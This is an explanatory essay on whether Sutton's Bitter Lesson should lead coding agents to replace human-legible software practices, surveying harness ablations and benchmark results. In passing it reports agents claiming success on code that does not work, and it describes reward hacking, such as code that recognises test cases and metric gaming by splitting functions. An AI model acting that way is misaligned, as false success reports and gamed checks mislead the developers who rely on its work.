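# The Bitter Lesson and Software Engineering: Should Practices Learned by AI Replace Processes People Can Follow?

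## What did Sutton argue, and what would it mean for software development?

Over several decades, software engineers have worked out ways of designing, writing, testing and changing programs that a competent person can follow. Coding agents now write much of the code. These are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they finish a task. In *Genie Tarpit* (April 2026), the programmer Kent Beck asked how people can get valuable code out of such agents, which he calls genies. His possible answers included training on better code, better tests, better prompts and better harnesses (the software around the model). The last was to accept the "Bitter Lesson" and let the model work out its own style of development, "even if it turns out to be incomprehensible" to people. He wrote that nobody knows which answer is right.

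Beck helped create the methods that developers would give up under this last answer. The programme entry for his talk *Features With Futures* (2026) lists him as an original signer of the Agile Manifesto, the author of the Extreme Programming books and the "rediscoverer" of test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass.

### Features and futures

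Beck judges code on two axes, features and futures. Features are what the code does now, and futures, or optionality, are what people can get it to do later, once they have learned from the present features what they need. Features are close to yes or no, since software mostly either works or doesn't. Futures vary more, and a team can neglect them for a while without feeling the effects. In his newsletter, *Software Design*, Beck (2026) connects that neglect with Ward Cunningham's older term, technical debt.

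In *Why Does Development Slow?* (2025), Beck argues that each new feature leaves fewer options for later changes. A new project has no features and many options. The first feature makes the code more complicated, and whoever makes the next change must either keep that feature working or remove it. Progress is fast at first and then becomes very slow. Beck's remedy is to stop between features and tidy the code until the next one is easy to add. His repositories from projects without this pause include BPlusTree, BPlusTree2 and BPlusTree3, successive attempts at a data structure that databases use to keep records in order. Each time, he and the agent ran out of options and had to start again.

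*Genie Tarpit* compares teams and agents on two axes, how well their software works and how easy it is to change. Some teams did well on both, with tests and no tolerance for defects, as well as readable code, pair programming and thorough reviews. Most teams produced software that mostly worked and was hard to change. Agents left alone, Beck writes, do worse than most teams on both axes. They report success on code that does not work at all, and complexity piles up until they can make no further progress. In an earlier talk, *Kudzu to Garden*, Beck (2025) had already blamed agents' single-minded focus on features. These are one very experienced programmer's observations of the agents of 2025 and early 2026, and he gives no measurements.

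Neither axis measures whether a person can understand the code. Readability matters in Beck's scheme because human teams need it to make changes safely. If agents could keep changing unreadable code cheaply and without breaking anything, that code would score well on futures. So the last answer on his list is serious even by his own standard, if somebody can show that it works.

### Sutton's argument

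Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

Sutton starts from the fact that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. If it halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. Sutton says most researchers have worked as though the available computation were constant, in which case building in what people know about a subject is one of the only ways to do better. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes one that can't.

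Besides the falling price of computation, Sutton's argument needs a second premise, which is that building in human knowledge and using more computation get in each other's way. If each doubling of computation simply added a fixed amount to a program's performance, and human knowledge added a further amount on top, a program with both would stay ahead forever. Sutton grants that the two need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they grow attached to their approach. Hand-built knowledge also complicates a method, which makes it less able to take advantage of more computation. Anyone who applies the lesson to a new field has to show that human knowledge interferes there in some such way.

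Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. Search generates many possible courses of action and compares their outcomes. Learning adjusts a system's internal numbers using data or experience, so that the system does better next time.

The evidence for the lesson is historical, and Sutton sets it out as four observations:

1. Again and again, researchers have given their systems knowledge that people already had.
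2. The systems soon perform better, without exception, and the researchers find the work rewarding.
3. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further improvement.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

The lesson is bitter because most researchers wanted a different method to win. Sutton also argues, more broadly, that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only methods a system can use to discover things, not what people have already discovered.

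### The case of chess

A chess program cannot play out every possible game, so it looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, stops at some depth, and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. More computation lets the program search deeper. Programmers can build human knowledge into the scoring, such as how much a safe king is worth, or into the choice of which branches to follow.

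IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, report in *Deep Blue* that the losing version had 216 special-purpose chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. The winning version had 480 chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. Sutton recalls that most computer-chess researchers, who had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, were dismayed. They said that "brute force" might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and it was not how people played.

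The builders' account is more complicated than Sutton's, because the winning machine combined massive search with a great deal of human knowledge. Its evaluation function had over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. People designed them, and added a number of the new ones to address specific problems in the 1996 games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. After the 1996 defeat, Campbell and colleagues concluded that the machine's searching ability was acceptable, and they spent the vast majority of their time between the matches on the evaluation function. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so the match doesn't show how much each change contributed to the win.

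Twenty years later, chess programs did without most of that knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program given only the rules. It started with random play and trained a neural network on the results of games against itself. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and beat a world-champion program in each.

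The losing chess program was Stockfish, which combined search with an evaluation function that people had written and tuned over many years. According to the release notes for Stockfish 16.1, from 2024, its developers removed the handcrafted evaluation and now rely on neural networks alone to evaluate positions. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they trained on hundreds of billions of positions. They still contribute their own knowledge by choosing which features of the board the network receives, and they credit part of the new version's strength to inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

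Chess supports the direction of Sutton's argument, but the change was slow. Stockfish dropped its last handwritten evaluation 27 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue's developers met their goal in 1997 with a handwritten evaluation, which is a point in favour of using human knowledge when there is a deadline.

Sutton's other examples follow the same pattern. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that nobody could find handwritten rules that worked for Go, and programs had to learn from records of games and later from self-play. In speech recognition, beginning with a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that searched for edges and other hand-chosen shapes.

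### How a coding agent works

Suppose an online shop charges tax on the full price of discounted goods, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix this. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the developer's request, a list of available tools, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and any standing instructions. The model then produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

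The agent finds the tax calculation, edits it and runs the tests, round by round. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the developer instead of another tool request. One turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also has to shorten a long history.

A test is a small program that checks another one. In Beck's scheme, it sets up a situation, performs an operation and asserts what the result should be. Here the test might put a £100 coat with a £20 discount into a basket, calculate tax at 10 per cent, and assert that the tax is £8. The faulty code would return £10 and fail the test.

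The agent can then submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that must pass checks and be approved before anyone merges it. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes Codex proposing pull requests after running each task in an isolated sandbox preloaded with the team's code. Approval usually involves code review, in which another developer reads the change and accepts it or sends it back. The practice dates back at least to 1976, when Michael Fagan published a paper on code inspections, as Beck recalls in *Coding with Genies*. A reviewer who cannot follow a change has a good reason to reject it, so a team that wants legible code can require it during review.

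### Where an agent's habits come from

The model inside a coding agent first learns to predict text, including a lot of code that people wrote. This may not be a clear instance of the Bitter Lesson. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the point in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton answered that language models do exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them. Patel suggested that such learning could start from human text. Sutton replied that this is possible in principle, but that in practice people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

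Outcome-based reinforcement learning comes closer to what Sutton has in mind. The model attempts a programming task many times. An automatic check, such as a set of tests, scores the final result of each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. If reading the tests before the code leads to more successes, training strengthens that habit, whether or not anyone thought of it. The model can thus acquire a learned practice, a way of working that no person wrote down for it.

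Training of this kind strengthens only what the score measures. Tests at the end of a task measure whether the features work. The score leaves out how easily the code can be changed later, unless the designers of the training also score how well later changes to the same code turn out. A model may even get the score without doing the work, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Beck complains that agents pursue features at the expense of everything else. This is roughly what one would expect from such training, though he does not show that training is the cause.

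### Three meanings of practice

People apply the Bitter Lesson to different parts of software development. Some apply it to the harness, whose designers choose the tools and limits and sometimes impose a workflow, a fixed sequence in which one call to the model writes a plan, another writes the code and a third checks it. If Sutton's argument holds, this kind of structure should help today's models but hold back later ones. Web Directions, which runs courses and events for software professionals, asks whether the "magic" of products such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex lies in the harness or in the underlying model.

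A second meaning is the method the agent follows within its harness. In the tax example, the agent could write the £8 test before changing the code, afterwards, or not at all. It could tidy the calculation first or patch it without tidying. A team can prescribe the method in an instruction file, which tells the agent how to work, or leave it to habits the model learned in training.

Practice can also mean the form of the code an agent produces, including its names, the size of its pieces and how they depend on one another. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Rooker (2026), a working developer, applies Sutton's essay to this kind of practice. Rooker argues that AI has made code so easy to produce that elegant code is no longer worth the effort, because an agent can write generic code that does the job just as well, if less efficiently. In Beck's terms, this is an argument about features, and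 it does not consider how hard the generic code will be to change next year.

The lesson could hold for one of these and fail for another, and some mistakes would be harder to undo than others. If a team finds that its harness has become a hindrance, it can delete it in an afternoon, and it can change the instructions about method just as easily. Code is harder to replace because it may run for years, and every later change has to start from it. A team could therefore reduce the harness to a few tools and a sandbox, leave the method to the model, and still refuse any code that a person cannot read. Another team could let the agent write code in any form, but keep it behind tests and approvals that people designed. Beck's phrase "style of development" covers the method and arguably the code, but he lists better harnesses as a separate remedy. An experiment in which agents do better without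 a prescribed workflow would be evidence about the harness, but would not settle whether people should be able to read the code agents write.

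## Does an argument about AI research carry over to engineering?

Sutton drew his lesson from games, speech and vision, where a researcher could soon find out whether a program had improved. Some software work is like that, since a test passes or fails in seconds. Other things a team wants from its code, such as being able to change it cheaply, show only much later. The lesson generalises from cases that had certain conditions in common, so it should carry over to engineering where the same conditions hold. Four of them matter most:

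1. People can measure the goal.
2. Feedback is cheap, so a system can make a great many attempts.
3. The available computation keeps growing.
4. The goal that people measure is the one they want.

### Chess and the five-year test

Chess meets all four. The rules define a win, a program can play millions of games against itself, hardware got cheaper for decades, and people who build a chess program want it to win. Breunig, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, points out that because the rules are airtight, a program that finds a way to game them does no harm.

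One goal that belongs among Beck's futures is that a team can still change its system at a reasonable cost in five years. Nobody knows today which changes the team will need, and how to measure maintainability is also uncertain. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Software Engineering* that people have traditionally defined maintainability relative to the limits of the human mind. The definition may have to change if agents do most of the maintenance.

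Feedback is also slow. As Hassan and colleagues point out, the effects of technical debt appear only when somebody has to change the affected code. Each system therefore yields one result every five years, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess within a day. New models may also arrive before a long study finishes, and researchers would then struggle to separate the effect of a practice from that of a model upgrade.

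Patel asked Sutton how a machine could learn from slow feedback when pursuing a goal like building a company, where the reward might come after ten years. Sutton answered that it can learn a value function, which predicts the eventual outcome from the present state. In chess, capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. Software developers might train such a predictor on the version histories of old projects, which record what later changes involved. But those histories mostly show what human programmers found hard, and an agent may learn to exploit any error in the predictor.

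A team might reward an agent for writing short functions, because they tend to be easier to change. The agent can earn the reward by cutting a long function into ten meaningless pieces, which doesn't make the code any easier to change. Companies have the same problem with the targets they set for people. Breunig recalls a former Google employee explaining that because staff usually set the year's goals at the end of the first quarter, they should list things they had already done.

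The two goals differ less on computation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to Sutton's essay in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that Moore's law was slowing. He wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip going from one year to twenty. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen also expected a slowdown, but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. According to an early 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib, the pace depends on investment, energy and data as well as technology.

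A team might bet that agents in 2031, with more computation, will be able to clean up whatever today's agents write, so it needn't worry much now about keeping code easy to change. That bet is reasonable for code with thorough tests, but worse for a system whose rules are recorded only in its code, because even a better agent can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down.

Some software tasks meet the conditions almost as well as chess does. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix on a case in which AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months. The result now runs on millions of developers' machines. The AI was translating a program from one programming language to another, so developers could use the old version as an oracle to check the new one. Dix thinks people who dismiss the achievement for that reason underrate it, and that AI can do the same wherever somebody builds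 a way to verify the work and gives proper direction. If he is right, the important boundary lies within software development and depends on whether somebody can check the work easily and thoroughly.

### The case for carrying the lesson over

Ethan Mollick's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, applies the lesson to organisations in general. He argues that companies are messier than their managers believe. One chief executive put his head on the table after a manager walked him through a map of how his firm really worked. Automation usually begins with mapping such processes, but Mollick suggests that this may be unnecessary. A company could define what a good sales report looks like, train AI to produce one, and let it work out its own process, which might be more efficient but harder to understand than the one people had used.

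Mollick compared two agents. Manus follows elaborate handwritten instructions and always begins with a to-do list. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent on its final results, regardless of the steps it took. Mollick asked both to chart the ratings of the best human and computer chess players over time. ChatGPT agent found more credible sources, and when he asked for a working Excel file, its version worked, while the one from Manus had errors. A single task is weak evidence, and the two agents also ran on different models. Mollick puts more weight on how each will improve. Manus needs more careful work by hand, while ChatGPT agent needs more chips and examples. He leaves open whether organisations will resemble chess.

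Breunig replied that everything depends on Mollick's condition that an organisation "can define quality", which most organisations he has met find very hard. Quality is easier to define for software than for sales reports. Hassan and colleagues observe that compiler errors, test results and defect rates already give developers numbers to train models on.

In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, Raykar applies the argument to coding agents. He describes programmers who keep a folder of instruction files for roles such as planner, story writer and reviewer, full of capital letters, pleas and threats. Weaker models needed some of this. He argues that models that have learned to pursue goals through reinforcement learning do better with an objective, some tools and an environment in which they can check their own work. He points to the system prompt of OpenAI's Codex tool, which shrank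 from about 300 lines to about 100 with a new model. Earlier coding tools also chose in advance which passages of a codebase the model would see, while newer ones let the model search for itself. These examples show that the designers of agents came to believe in simplification, and the designers had good reason to test that belief, but the examples don't measure how much simplification helped.

If a model can't yet do a task, Raykar recommends that developers build by hand whatever makes it work today and make those parts easy to remove. He also lists needs he expects to remain even with better training, such as retries after a failure and good interface design.

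*Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026), first posted as *The End of Software Engineering*, argues formally that people can't handle a system beyond some size with any realistic resources, but a large enough model can. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair may or may not interact, so there are 2 to the power of n(n − 1)/2 possible patterns of interaction. Ten components have 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns. The argument treats people's capacity to reason about such patterns as fixed, and a model's as growing with the computation used to train it.

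The counting doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An eleventh component multiplies the number of patterns by 1,024, so a model whose capacity doubled every year would need ten years to catch up with one extra component. Designers cope with large systems by restricting which parts may interact, rather than by considering every pattern. If each of 1,000 components may interact with at most four others, there are at most 2,000 interactions to check, against 499,500 possible pairs. With a fixed limit like this, the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of components. Cao mentions modular design of this kind but wrongly holds that it only reduces a constant factor. Models may well come to handle larger systems than people can, but this argument gives no reason to think they could do so without modular design, which is one of the practices people worked out.

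Cao also reports evidence that the change will take time. In EvoClaw, a benchmark from 2026, agents make a long series of changes to the same software, so early mistakes carry over into later work. Across 12 leading models, scores fell from above 80 per cent on isolated tasks to at most 38 per cent. EvoClaw is a small-scale version of the five-year test, and the agents of early 2026 did badly on it. Yet the benchmark weakens the case for limits, because it turns a slow, vague goal into one that developers can measure in days and train on. Cao expects several more years of research before fully autonomous development becomes reliable. The paper's later version says that software engineering is expanding rather than ending.

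### Where the human work goes

Hassan and colleagues accept the lesson but think it applies most strongly where data is abundant, as in common tasks like building a web application. They think it applies less well to novel tasks and niche fields, where people must still supply the overall structure. In their view, a skilled engineer knows when to impose a workflow and when to let the agent work without one.

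Scarce data may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and AlphaZero needed no human games. Such training needs a reliable way to check results, but even a novel task can have one. For example, anyone can test whether a new compression program restores the original file and measure how small the compressed file is. Whether the argument carries over to an engineering task therefore probably depends more on good feedback than on abundant data.

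Brooks made a different objection in 2019, and it still holds up. He argued that supposedly general methods only move human ingenuity to another part of the work. The image-recognition networks of the time could find an object anywhere in a picture because people had designed their first layers to do so. They couldn't recognise a colour as the same in different light, as people can, and one of them mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed-limit sign. Larger training sets might fix this, but then people would be putting their knowledge into the data and its labels. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including all the human work.

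When a team deletes its workflow, somebody still has to build the sandbox, write or approve the tests and decide what counts as success. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) is a case study of an expert who produced a working product with agents. He inspected little of their code, but used years of knowledge about design, architecture and validation to supervise them. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) proposes that people specify, build and test a group of agents, which then produces the software.

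This is consistent with a narrower form of the lesson, in which knowing how to write code becomes less valuable but knowing what to ask for and what to check does not. One expert's project can't establish that, because it doesn't show how a beginner would have fared with the same agents or whether later models will need as much supervision.

### What Sutton has said since 2025

In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company, Keen, to found his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the new venture, he again judged language models a mixed example of the Bitter Lesson, positive because they scaled so far and negative because the internet is finite.

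Sutton also made clear that the lesson permits sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale with computation. This answers one of Breunig's objections to the lesson, which is that Stockfish overtook a rival program, Leela, by putting a small neural network inside an efficient search, while Leela used a much larger network. Search and learning are both methods Sutton recommends. Breunig's practical point still holds, since a chess program that runs on a phone is more useful to most people than one that needs a data centre.

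Sutton is much more sceptical about training on artificial data, which he told Sequoia Capital was "a big mistake". The world is far more complex than any simulation of it, so a system has to keep learning from what actually happens. In mathematics and games, by contrast, the consequences of each move are known in advance. Software resembles both cases, because a sandbox can show exactly what a program does with a given input but not how customers' needs will have changed in three years.

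In the 2025 interview, Patel suggested that coding agents were getting better at producing designs that developers find satisfying. Sutton replied that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, finds a solution to the problems it has seen. Where several solutions exist, it doesn't favour one that will also work well in new situations, and people fiddle with the system until they get one. Training agents only to pass tests therefore gives no reason to expect them to produce designs that are easier to extend. Their designs may still improve, as Patel suggested, but on Sutton's account people deserve some of the credit. Sutton also said that the Bitter Lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and needn't hold for the next 70 years.

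### The long run and this quarter

Nielsen complains that the word "ultimately" in Sutton's essay could mean five years, twenty or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence. Similarly, a team may believe that general methods will ultimately win and still not know whether to delete its workflow this quarter.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a bare agent fails 60 per cent of its tasks today, and better models halve this failure rate, f, every eight months. A workflow catches half of the failures but causes new ones in 10 per cent of tasks, for instance by forcing the agent to stick to a bad plan. With the workflow, the agent fails f/2 + 10 per cent of the time.

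| Months from now | Bare agent fails | Agent with workflow fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | 30% | 25% |
| 12.7 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 24 | 7.5% | 13.75% |

The two failure rates are equal when f = f/2 + 10, which means f is 20 per cent. That is a third of the starting rate, and f takes about 12.7 months to reach it if it halves every eight months. By then, a team with 100 tasks a month would have avoided about 104 failures by using the workflow. If the team never removed the workflow, the extra failures would cancel out that whole advantage by about month 33. It therefore makes sense for the team to use the workflow this quarter, but not to base its long-term plans on it.

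The result depends on the assumptions. If the workflow added only 2 points of failure, it would stay ahead for about 31 months, and if it added none, the bare agent would never overtake it. This illustrates Sutton's point about interference. The workflow would also stay ahead if the bare agent's failure rate stopped falling at 25 per cent, because the agent with the workflow would fail 22.5 per cent of the time.

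The model treats all failures alike and assumes the team notices them. Econlib describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which more computation raises average quality, but errors remain and are scattered unpredictably among similar-looking tasks. In that case, a team could learn little from a falling average failure rate about whether the agent will get the team's own billing system right. A design that passes every test today but makes next year's changes expensive would count as a success in every row of the table.

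### Understanding as an aim

Even a perfect forecast of performance would not settle whether people should be able to understand the software. Sutton's argument concerns the best way to reach a given goal, and Beck's scheme treats readable code only as a means to safe changes. But people may also want to understand software for its own sake, or because they owe someone an explanation. For example, when a public agency refuses a person a benefit, that person may be entitled to hear from an official which rule the program applied and why.

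Hassan and colleagues argue that software's goals embody values, risks and trade-offs between people's interests, and that accountable humans must own those goals however capable agents become. Nobody has to read every line to do this, since an official could understand the rules without understanding the code. But a team has to decide what people must be able to explain before it can judge whether a method nobody can follow has done better.

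## Does the harness around a model still help as models improve?

Researchers can test a harness more easily than the other things developers might leave to the model, because they can keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. Every harness gives the model tools, permissions and feedback. Many also direct the model's work, for example by prescribing a workflow, dividing the task among several agents or choosing which attempt to develop further. Sutton's argument applies to directing the model's work, but it gives no reason to think that a model will stop needing a way to run its code.

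### From fixed pipelines to a hundred lines

Some harnesses of 2024 left the model few decisions. Agentless had no agent loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents and harnesses, describes it as a fixed pipeline that locates a fault, repairs it and checks the repair. SWE-agent let the model choose its own steps but gave it special commands for viewing and editing files. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) notes that Agentless was competitive with agents that chose their own steps.

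The SWE-agent team later asked whether an agent could be "100x simpler" and still work nearly as well, and built mini-SWE-agent to find out. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and it gives the model a command line and little else. The project's page, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, lists a score above 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects.

With the models of early 2025, this simplicity lowered scores. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared results from the benchmark's leaderboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 per cent of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4 per cent in OpenHands, a much larger harness. With the next model, Claude 4 Sonnet, the difference fell from 13.6 points to 5.5. Between the same two models, SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent, its simpler successor, fell from 9.6 points to 4.1.

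We can't tell from SWE-bench Verified whether this trend has continued, because the benchmark no longer separates strong models. Vals AI, which runs models on many benchmarks and now lists this one as archived, shows the models in 20th to 32nd place all scoring between 78.2 and 82.2 per cent. With 500 tasks, a score near 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Inkling Small scored 82.2 per cent at a listed cost of $0.13, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.0 per cent at $2.42.

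Many published scores also don't measure how much a harness helps. SWE-bench runs a separate leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, so that people can compare the models fairly. Willison pointed out that because every model gets the same prompt, the results don't show how good different harnesses are. Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained recent models specifically on this style of task. If so, the shrinking advantage of large harnesses on SWE-bench may partly reflect that training.

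### A strategy the model found for itself

Competitive programming offered an early sign that training could replace a hand-built strategy. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two models on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. One of them, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and a strategy that people had designed. It worked as follows for each part of a problem:

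1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It also wrote 256 test inputs, and the system ran the candidates on them.
3. The system grouped candidates whose outputs were identical.
4. It ranked the groups with a learned score and penalties for failed tests, which the developers had tuned on earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest parts.

With this strategy, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random picks from its candidates would have averaged 156 points, so the strategy added about 57 points.

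The later model, o3, had much more reinforcement learning and no such strategy. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, sampled 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On the contest site Codeforces, o1-ioi was rated 1,807 without its strategy and 2,214 with it, while o3 was rated 2,724. During training, o3 had learned to check its work. It often wrote a slow, simple solution and compared the output with that of its faster one. Nobody had prescribed this, though it resembles part of the strategy people had built for o1-ioi.

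OpenAI changed the model and the strategy together and gives no score for o3 with the old strategy. So the result shows that a better model could do without that strategy, but not that it would have held the model back. Better feedback would also have helped o1-ioi more than the selection strategy did. When OpenAI dropped the selection strategy and allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi's score rose to 362, because the contest's own tests then identified the correct programs.

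Other teams still build such strategies for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level on the 2025 olympiad by grouping and ranking many candidate solutions from gpt-oss-120b. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) still relies on a designed procedure, GenCorrect, which generates and refines solutions in rounds. These procedures partly serve to apply more computation to search, as Sutton recommends. The part people design by hand is mainly the rule for choosing among the results.

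### Taking a harness apart

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested the parts of a harness separately. Their tasks came mainly from MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions in which an agent trains a machine-learning model and can win a medal by matching the best human entries. They held the hardware, the time and the agent's own model fixed, using GLM 5.2 in most experiments.

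The largest effect came from letting the model work directly with files and code. In one condition, the model received a description of the task and the data and had to return a complete program as text. If the program crashed, the harness sent back the error. In the other, the model could open files, run code and debug it. The time limit was six hours in both conditions. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did much better when they could run code themselves, and the weaker Gemma 4 also improved.

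Once a model had this access, adding more to the harness helped little. The researchers compared four rules for deciding what to work on over 24 hours: refine the latest attempt, refine the best one, balance promising attempts against neglected ones, or always start from scratch. The largest difference between rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Malena, a single long session in which the model made these decisions itself, won medals more often than any of the four.

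Adding agents didn't improve on this. On 14 competitions, Malena won medals in 55.7 per cent of runs. The figure was 45.2 per cent when the agent could delegate to helpers and 52.4 per cent when three agents worked in parallel. When those three could also send one another messages, it fell to 33.3 per cent.

Brilliantov and colleagues then ran four published systems under the same conditions. On a set of 30 competitions with GLM 5.2, Malena won medals 62.5 per cent of the time, against 47.1 per cent for the best rival. With a small model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate systems did better than Malena on average, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The team acknowledges that it may have tuned its own agent better than the others, and it tried to reduce this risk by fixing bugs in the other systems. Malena's model calls cost about $12 a run with GLM 5.2, against $2 for one rival,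 because its single session resends its growing history at every turn.

Malena also has a harness, which includes tools for registering a submission, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. The harness prompts the model to continue whenever it stops. Most of this is practical support rather than advice on how to win a competition.

### Does structure interfere with better models?

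These results show that much of the machinery is redundant with a strong model. Sutton's argument requires that it also interfere with further improvement, which these results don't show. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such interference in *SimpleEvol*. In their experiments, language models write heuristics, which are quick rules for problems too hard to solve exactly, such as finding the shortest route through many cities.

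The researchers gave each framework a handcraftedness score, M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q). M is the number of components that control the search, K is the number of kinds of request to the model, and Q is the average number of model calls. They ran each framework with ten models and fitted a straight line to its performance against the models' scores on general benchmarks. A steeper slope means the framework gains more from a better model.

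| Framework | Handcraftedness | Slope, city routes | Slope, delivery routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

Interference would produce exactly this order. But there are only four frameworks, and the performance score exaggerates differences near the top. The score is roughly one divided by the gap between the route found and a reference route, so cutting that gap from 10 to 8 per cent adds 2.5, while cutting it from 4 to 2 per cent adds 25. A framework that starts with better routes therefore tends to show a steeper slope.

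SimpleEvol's advantage doesn't come only from the measure, however. With GPT-5-mini, its average gap on 50-city routes was 4.8 per cent, against 8.0 per cent for ReEvo. SimpleEvol keeps some structure, including summaries of earlier attempts and a record of the best heuristic so far. When the researchers removed that record in tests with a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, the gap on 50-city routes rose from 10.0 to 14.6 per cent. They didn't report whether a stronger model would need the record as much.

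### Harder software tasks

In both studies, the agent could score its own attempts. An agent working on ordinary software often has to decide for itself what to check, and the evidence for that kind of work is more mixed.

Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points to 2.7 as the Qwen models improved. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent can run an existing program and must write a new codebase that behaves the same way. Weaker models gained little or nothing from OpenCode, and only the strongest gained consistently.

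By contrast, *SWE-Serve* (2026) found that the harnesses OpenAI and Anthropic built for their own models did no better than mini-SWE-agent. Its 53 tasks are set in software that runs language models for users.

| Model and benchmark | mini-SWE-agent | Larger harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 52.8 | 66.4 (OpenHands) | +13.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 64.9 | 70.4 (OpenHands) | +5.5 |
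| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-bench Pro | 33.7 | 34.3 (OpenCode) | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, ProgramBench | 45.1 | 52.5 (OpenCode) | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ProgramBench | 42.9 | 51.7 (OpenCode) | +8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 73.6 (Codex) | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 69.8 (Claude Code) | −5.7 |

Different reasoning settings may explain part of this. Hu and colleagues ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, while *SWE-Serve* used maximum reasoning effort. A harness that organises the work probably helps more when the model can't first reason about how to organise it. The tasks differ too, since rebuilding a whole program takes more exploration than changing an existing one. On 53 tasks, a difference of 1.9 points is about one task, so the safest conclusion from *SWE-Serve* is that the commercial harnesses gave no visible advantage.

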